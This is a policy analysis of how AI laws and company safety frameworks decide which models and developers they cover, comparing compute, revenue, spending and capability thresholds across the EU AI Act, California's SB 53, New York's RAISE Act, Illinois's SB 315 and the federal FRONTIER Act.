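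They conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide what safeguards a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues recommend much the same in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions. A model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, since harm also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards exist, and training compute is an even less direct proxy.

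The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions whether training compute is a proxy for risk at all and warns that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete, according to Heim and Koessler's summary of her 2024 paper. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if developers get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, a rule based on training compute misses much of what makes the model capable.

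Some of these errors are tolerable if a threshold serves only as a filter. They are less tolerable in proposed international agreements that would ban training above a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. Four give figures, and their limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The proposal with the strictest limit would also begin to regulate training at 10^22 FLOP, below the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

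### How well compute tracks ability

Epoch AI's methods provide a test of the claim that compute tracks ability. When a developer does not disclose enough about a language model's training, Epoch estimates its compute from its benchmark scores. To check the method, Epoch withheld the true figure for several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is close, given that the models' compute varied by a factor of more than fifty, but an error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

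Epoch limited this comparison to models of similar efficiency. Over longer periods the relationship shifts, and Patel and Han (2026) measured this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or roughly 1.9-fold a year.

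These models used at most 10^19 FLOP, a million times less than the European threshold, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered data helps large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements in algorithms help more as training runs grow. Small experiments would then underestimate the value of those improvements. It is hard to say which effect is larger without data that only the companies have.

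A compute threshold set between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have covered the weaker model and exempted the stronger. OpenAI released GPT-5 about six months after GPT-4.5, and it was more capable at most tasks, yet it reportedly took less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate and the report about GPT-5 are both right, GPT-5 was also below 10^26, and a law with that threshold would have missed OpenAI's main model of 2025. Epoch rates its estimate as low-precision, however, and an error of less than a factor of two would put GPT-4.5 over 10^26.

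### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, which takes most of the compute in a traditional training run. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

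A law can include this compute in the total, as California's does. The EU's recital 111 also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model wrote). Including it answers the accounting objection. The larger objection is that if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more ability than one used for pretraining, two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it.

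The training compute total excludes the operations a model performs when answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act's compute line nor the revoked American order addresses them. A dense model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so Llama 3.1 would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning on one problem. Its training took as much compute as 47 million such answers. A user could make the model reason a hundred times longer about one problem without coming near the scale of a training run.

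More thinking helps some models more than others, and a developer usually has to train a model first to use the extra time well. Epoch AI found that progress on several capability measures sped up in the same few months that developers expanded reinforcement learning and the compute used for answers. Because developers expanded both at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Progress did not speed up on one other measure, in which a model gets only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

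*Beyond Training* still considers the threshold useful as a first screen during training, but argues that it cannot govern what happens afterwards. This seems a fair answer to Ord if companies keep building their best reasoning systems on very large models, but a poor one if a model well below the threshold can match those systems when its user pays for more computation.

### Learning from a larger model

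Distillation is the most direct way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on answers written by a large "teacher" model, and the student gains some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI thinks the small versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3-mini, were probably below 10^25, but expects that o1 and o3 were above it.

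Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, brings a model only slightly closer to the threshold. If a company has Llama 3.1 write a trillion tokens for a student model to learn from, that takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the EU threshold. Training the teacher took far more compute, but the student's total does not include it. Including it would put almost every developer that uses synthetic data over the threshold, even for a small model that corrects spelling. A company that copies answers from a competitor's model also may not know how much compute the competitor used.

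DeepSeek's R1 shows that a model below the compute threshold can still be highly capable. On its release in January 2025, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. V3, the model it was built on, had used about a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption. The Commission could designate such a model, but only after someone had noticed what it could do, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

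### Measurement and cost

The claim that developers can measure compute before release has held up better. A company planning to train a frontier model has to reserve chips months ahead, and it knows the number of parameters and tokens. The main uncertainty is whether to include things like failed runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that continues after the first release.

Training compute is harder to measure from outside. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but describes only 9 of those estimates as high-precision. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch cannot confidently rule out that they are above it. A regulator with access to a developer's records can make a more accurate estimate, as long as the developer kept them honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that existing rules rely on figures that companies report themselves.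 Navies in the 1920s also reported their own tonnage. A developer slightly over the threshold could understate its reinforcement learning compute more easily than it could hide the main training run.

Training costs keep most small developers below the thresholds, at least for now. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, and reaching 10^26 would cost about $140 million. These sums exclude salaries and failed experiments, yet few universities or start-ups could afford even the smaller one.

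This protection weakens as chips improve. If the price of an operation halves, so does the cost of reaching the threshold, and the rule begins to cover developers with smaller budgets. A small developer that distils a larger model or finds a better method might also produce a capable model without spending enough to be covered. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier, but it doesn't prove that every exempt model is weak.

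### How a fixed line drifts

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is near the middle of the usual estimates. After t years, an ability that first required C0 requires

C(t) = C0 ÷ 3^t

An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, took 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026. The compute required fell below the European threshold of 10^25 after about two years and one month. At the slower rate of 1.9-fold a year that Patel and Han's experiments suggest, that tenfold fall would take a little over three and a half years.

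A lawmaker who wants to keep covering models of the same ability should therefore lower the threshold every year. But the largest training runs are also growing, and Epoch AI's 2025 projection assumes that their compute keeps increasing 4.6-fold a year. A lawmaker who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the threshold at about that rate. The table shows how the threshold would change under each aim, starting from 10^25.

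| Years after setting the line | To keep covering the same ability | To keep the same distance from the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^26 |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 2,600. A threshold that stays at 10^25 is then too high for one purpose and too low for the other. People who agree completely about the technology could still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

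The choice depends on what the rule is for. If the danger is that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, that ability matters as much in 2026 as it did in 2023, even if other companies have since built better models. More developers can also afford to build a model that has it. If the danger comes from abilities that nobody has yet seen or tested, the newest models deserve most of the attention, and it makes sense to stop applying the rule to older ones.

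The AI Act's text fits the relative aim better. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. On that reading, the Commission should have raised the compute threshold by now. But Article 51's reference to algorithmic improvements would also support lowering it, since such improvements let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Leaving the threshold at 10^25 avoids the choice, but it means that the threshold covers more models each year.

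### How many models pass each line

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 includes nothing newer than mid-2025, so the current number is certainly higher. Only two of its numerical estimates are above 10^26, those for Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Epoch could say only that several others, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were likely above 10^25.

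In May 2025 it projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its median projection by 2030 is 235, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

The rules may cover more models than these totals suggest. Epoch counts V3 and R1 as one model because they share a training run, but a regulator might have to consider each. Its projections also include only notable models, meaning those that are widely used, heavily cited or among the best of their time. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 when Epoch made its projection, only 156 were notable. As a threshold falls behind the frontier, more of the models above it will be ordinary ones that the projections omit.

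Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds. That follows if developers must meet a full set of duties for each model above the threshold. If crossing it leads only to a short examination, regulators might be able to manage a few hundred models. The EU requires much more for models in its systemic-risk category, including model evaluations, reports of serious incidents and strong cybersecurity.

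### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should base shared safety standards on another number, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means a better model, whether the improvement came from more compute or a better method. He also published the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code.

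These figures gave outsiders a rare view of how fast frontier models were improving before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February, 7.1 times as fast.

The effect on compute thresholds depends on why improvement sped up. If OpenAI simply began much larger training runs, its compute totals should reflect that, and a threshold would cover the new models. If it found more efficient methods, the same compute now produces a more capable model, and any fixed threshold is going out of date faster than the threefold estimate implies. Loss figures alone cannot show which of these happened.

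In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) combines these explanations by suggesting that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its technical problems and applied two years of accumulated research along with more compute. On this account, the jump is mostly one company catching up, and expecting the same rate for years would be a mistake. That explanation also fits the earlier data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports, but doubts, Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

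Loss avoids the drift in the table above because it measures the result of pretraining rather than the effort. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But companies test their models on different text and divide it into tokens differently, so their losses are not comparable without a common test. A developer can also plan compute in advance but learns a model's final loss only after training, although researchers can often forecast it fairly well.

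Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica, citing Anthropic's post, adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Compute thresholds can include the operations used for reinforcement learning, whereas under a limit on loss GPT-4o and o3 would count as nearly the same model.

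## Frontier developer: defining the category by company

California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which AI models count as frontier models. They reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators added this revenue test mainly to spare small companies.

The cost of reaching the compute threshold was once enough to limit the rules to companies with large budgets, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could also track chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up. But as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers companies with smaller budgets. Critics made this complaint about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and legislators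 amended it to cover only those that also cost at least $100 million to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it regulated only the largest models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also leaves small models out. His objection applies to that law too, although it mostly requires disclosure, so the public has less reason to expect protection from it.

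### The definitions in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. This excludes a model that only forecasts the weather, however much compute its training used. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

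A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold. The word "intends" covers a company at the start of a training run. The clause also seems to exclude companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with a thousandth as much compute. The resulting model exceeds the threshold, but the start-up has not itself used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

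A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company can leave this category if its revenue falls. The act doesn't provide a similar way to stop being a frontier developer, so a company that trained one model above the compute threshold appears to remain one even after the model is obsolete.

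| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No further duty |
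| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, the revenue test also limits enforcement. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million breaks the law if it never publishes its report, but the state's Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty under the act. Employees can still sue over retaliation.

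### Bargaining over scope

Legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature.

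That last change may matter more than the higher revenue threshold. A fast-growing company with $300 million in revenue could soon exceed the new threshold anyway. But changing the definitions now takes another bill, which gives opponents another chance to bargain.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill, as did labour and AI safety groups.

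New York's RAISE Act originally applied a spending test to developers. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* describes the version that the New York legislature passed in June 2025. A frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. The duties applied only to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The act exempted universities doing academic research.

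In March 2026, New York dropped the compute-cost test and the distillation clause and adopted definitions close to California's. The change widened the model category, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts regardless of what it cost to train. But a laboratory that has spent $200 million on compute and sold almost nothing is no longer subject to the heaviest duties.

Losing the distillation clause was a smaller concession than it appears, because the clause applied only to developers that had already spent $100 million on frontier training. It would have covered a leading company's small models but not a model that a start-up spent $10 million distilling from a competitor's.

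### Illinois and Congress

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same $500 million threshold as California's and takes effect in January 2027, though many duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The main difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, a duty California had dropped.

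Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, standards and the effect on open-source work. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information, which addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. These amendments dealt more with the bill's requirements than with which companies it covered. Illinois could probably avoid a long argument over coverage because California had already had one.

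In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the state laws apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers. A laboratory that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but had no revenue would therefore have had no frontier developer duties. A House Democratic commission on AI criticised the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

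The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised bill that its sponsors introduced on 23 July, removes the revenue minimum for ordinary frontier developers and adds spending to the tests for larger ones. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large one would also have to let a licensed outside organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

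Fifty million dollars over three years is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure, so the spending test is usually harder to meet. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $400 million on AI over three years would count as large in California but not under the federal bill.

Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. They would have to consider advances in algorithms, but if those advances made models at 10^25 operations dangerous, they could not extend the bill to those models.

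Supporters say the bill focuses on the companies that matter. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors also want one national standard. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill's preemption clause targets. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

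### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers, regardless of the properties of any one model. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

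They accept that any such test is a proxy, and argue that training compute is a worsening one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They add that counting compute better would not help if a covered model discovered a more efficient design and its developer used that design to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model should be covered because its design came from a covered one.

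Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger lies in how a company operates. A developer could fail to guard an algorithm that a foreign government wants, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It could also own a capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, which could be dangerous only when combined. These are good reasons for company-wide duties, but a law can impose such duties and still use a model to decide which companies it covers. SB 53 does this by requiring safety frameworks to address internal use and the security of unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

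They also argue that the leading companies and their spending change more slowly than the leading models. They draw a comparison with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs product by product. A dollar threshold would also go out of date if every serious developer's spending kept multiplying, but they claim only that legislators would need to update it less often and could follow the changes more easily.

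A company test also removes the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found in any of its models. A test based on models needs a rule for when a modified model counts as new, and the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification".

One objection is that a developer could divide its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that this would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leading companies would still need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer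 for the rest. California's legislators made a similar admission in the findings of SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

The sample statute also partly defines the technology. The $1 billion must be spent on research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can reason at least as well as a typical human. A company could dispute how much of its budget had that aim. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on any kind of AI development, which is easier to audit but would include a carmaker's spending on driving software.

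### Four hard cases

The table applies four definitions to invented companies. "Basic" means that the company has only the duties of an ordinary frontier developer.

| Company | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a strong model (3 × 10^26 operations), $10 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in annual AI spending | Basic | Covered if it passes the compute-cost tests | Basic | Covered |
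| Retailer with a weak model (1.2 × 10^26), $50 billion in revenue and $200 million in AI spending | Large | Covered if it passes the compute-cost tests | Basic | Not covered |
| The same laboratory as a subsidiary of the retailer | Large | Covered if it passes the compute-cost tests | Large, if the retailer counts as an affiliate | Covered |
| Foreign developer of a downloadable model (3 × 10^26), with $1 billion in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending | Large | Covered if it passes the cost tests and the model has a link to New York | Large, if it operates in American commerce | Covered |

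Revenue is a weak test because investors can pay for a very capable model long before anyone buys access to it. The FRONTIER Act measures spending but exempts the laboratory from the duties of a large developer because it has too few customers. The $50 million minimum presumably protects start-ups, but a company that spends $2 billion a year can afford to write a safety framework. If the laboratory had reached the same ability with 5 × 10^24 operations, only the sample statute would still cover it.

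SB 53 is over-inclusive because it covers the retailer, whose revenue has nothing to do with its mediocre model. If the retailer's engineers had been more efficient and used 9 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not have applied at all.

For the subsidiary, the result depends on which companies count as affiliates. California includes any company that directly or indirectly controls the developer but does not define control, so it is unclear whether a cloud company with a large minority stake would count. The FRONTIER Act's definition refers to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

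SB 53 adds together affiliates' revenue but does not expressly add their compute. One company could pretrain a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and hand it to a sister company for reinforcement learning with another 5 × 10^25. The model's total training compute would exceed 10^26 operations, although neither company had used that much. A court might treat the two as one developer, since the act requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

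On paper, the foreign developer counts as a large developer under California's SB 53 because, as Gluck observes, the law does not explicitly limit its scope to companies based in the state. But collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be difficult. Once the model is public, American firms that only run it or fine-tune it lightly do not count as developers, so they do not have the foreign developer's duties.

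### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump changed the federal government's term for AI from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must now use the new term in official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

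The new federal term, "Super Intelligence", covers everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An email filter that predicts which messages are spam would seem to qualify. The term therefore includes systems far less capable than the frontier models in these laws, though most readers would take it to mean something far more capable.

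The order also requires the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition of AI. The adviser had not yet done so when Wiley published its alert on 2 October, and only Congress could enact the proposal. The FRONTIER Act uses the existing federal statute's definition of AI, so amending that statute could change who counts as a frontier developer under the bill, even if the 10^26 threshold stayed the same. SB 53 has its own definition of an AI model, so it would not change automatically.

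### California's annual review

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's three main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must recommend whether to update "frontier model" and "frontier developer" to cover models and companies at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listing showed no completed report as of August.

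Under these instructions, California's reviewers are to base the compute threshold on the most advanced models rather than on a fixed level of ability, a choice the EU's law leaves open. They would therefore recommend a higher threshold as the largest training runs grow. If the threshold rose, the law would no longer cover developers behind the frontier, even if their models were as dangerous as before.

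The department also has to prefer definitions that are simple, that let a company know before training whether it is covered, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue fits the first two criteria well, because last year's accounts already exist when a training run begins. Outsiders can check it easily only if the company publishes audited accounts, which many private companies do not. Training compute is even harder for them to verify. The department must align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the act's purposes, so a law like the FRONTIER Act could influence California's thresholds even without its preemption clause.

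## Dangerous capability: thresholds that depend on testing

California requires large frontier developers to write and follow a safety framework, but each company decides which abilities make a model dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this by setting capability thresholds, which describe things a model might help a person do, or might do alone, such as making a biological weapon. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute, but they need access to the model to find out whether it has passed a capability threshold. The company that built the model usually runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can also rewrite the threshold.

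### From a threat to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a company starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could contribute to a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the threat is that someone with a little laboratory training uses a model to make a known pathogen. OpenAI sets the threshold at the capabilities it thinks a model would need to make this much more likely.

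The company then chooses tests that should indicate whether a model is near the threshold. The biology tests include finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. A group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends safeguards, such as security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

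OpenAI has two capability levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" needs them even during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold", meant to warn that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If Google decides the model is still far from that level, it may move the alert threshold.

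The companies' definitions of disaster differ from the law's. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives the state's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents.

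### What the three companies count as dangerous

The table compares the thresholds in each company's latest framework. Anthropic's dates from July 2026, Google's from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025.

| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
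| New biological weapons | Can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new one without human intervention | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
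| AI research | Can "fully substitute" for all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automation | High: as useful as a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can "fully automate the work of any team" improving AI at Google |

Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage inside important institutions, but none for systems that could help people attack computers. The omission is notable because most of the disputes over OpenAI's thresholds in 2026 concerned cyberattacks.

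These definitions change often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the company's framework, all published within a span of less than two years.

### "Novice", "uplift" and "fully automate"

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic does not require the background to be relevant, and gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. A physics graduate who has never worked with bacteria seems to count for Anthropic but may not for OpenAI. Google classifies people by their resources. Members of a wealthy sect who had only basic training in biology would be novices under OpenAI's definition, but the sect might have too much money for Google's threshold.

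People often describe the danger as "substantial uplift", meaning a large increase in what someone can achieve. None of the three companies puts a number on it. Suppose that 2 in 100 untrained volunteers complete a harmless task that stands in for weapons work using the internet, and that 5 in 100 complete it with a model's help. The model has more than doubled the success rate, but 95 in 100 still fail. Google's wording might cover this model, because even a small rise in the chance of success adds a lot of expected harm if the weapon could kill millions. OpenAI's wording focuses on how much the model helps, which makes it easier to argue that the difference is too small.

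Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for new weapons is a world with the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from arguing that each model is only slightly more helpful than the last. But Google may still consider what rival models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it can make a similar comparison at that stage.

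"Fully automate" is no clearer. Google's phrase "any team" could mean every team or just one. Google also requires the AI system to cost about as much as the researchers it replaces, whereas Anthropic allows up to five times as much. A system that cost three times the researchers' salaries would meet Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google's.

Anthropic and OpenAI also set thresholds for the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, more compute and better algorithms together normally improve models ninefold in a year. Its threshold is double that pace, which would fit two years of progress into one and improve models 81-fold (9²). One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, that pace would improve models 59,049-fold in a year (9⁵). A company whose progress had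 tripled in speed would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

A company can confirm such a speed-up only after it has begun, and OpenAI calls its test a "lagging indicator". Anthropic also requires automation to be a plausible cause of much of the acceleration. Its staff could disagree about whether automation or more chips caused it, as outsiders did about the recent improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

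### Showing an ability and ruling it out

Many capability tests measure a skill that a dangerous model would need but that is not dangerous by itself. For example, a model that cannot break into a simple practice network almost certainly can't attack a well-defended company. Failing such a test can therefore rule out the dangerous ability, but passing it does not show that the model has that ability. Once models pass nearly every time, the test is saturated and can no longer rule anything out.

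Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. As a precaution, it applied its "ASL-3" safeguards, a set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision about cyberattacks nine months later. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes three tests, and OpenAI calls passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. Earlier models had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

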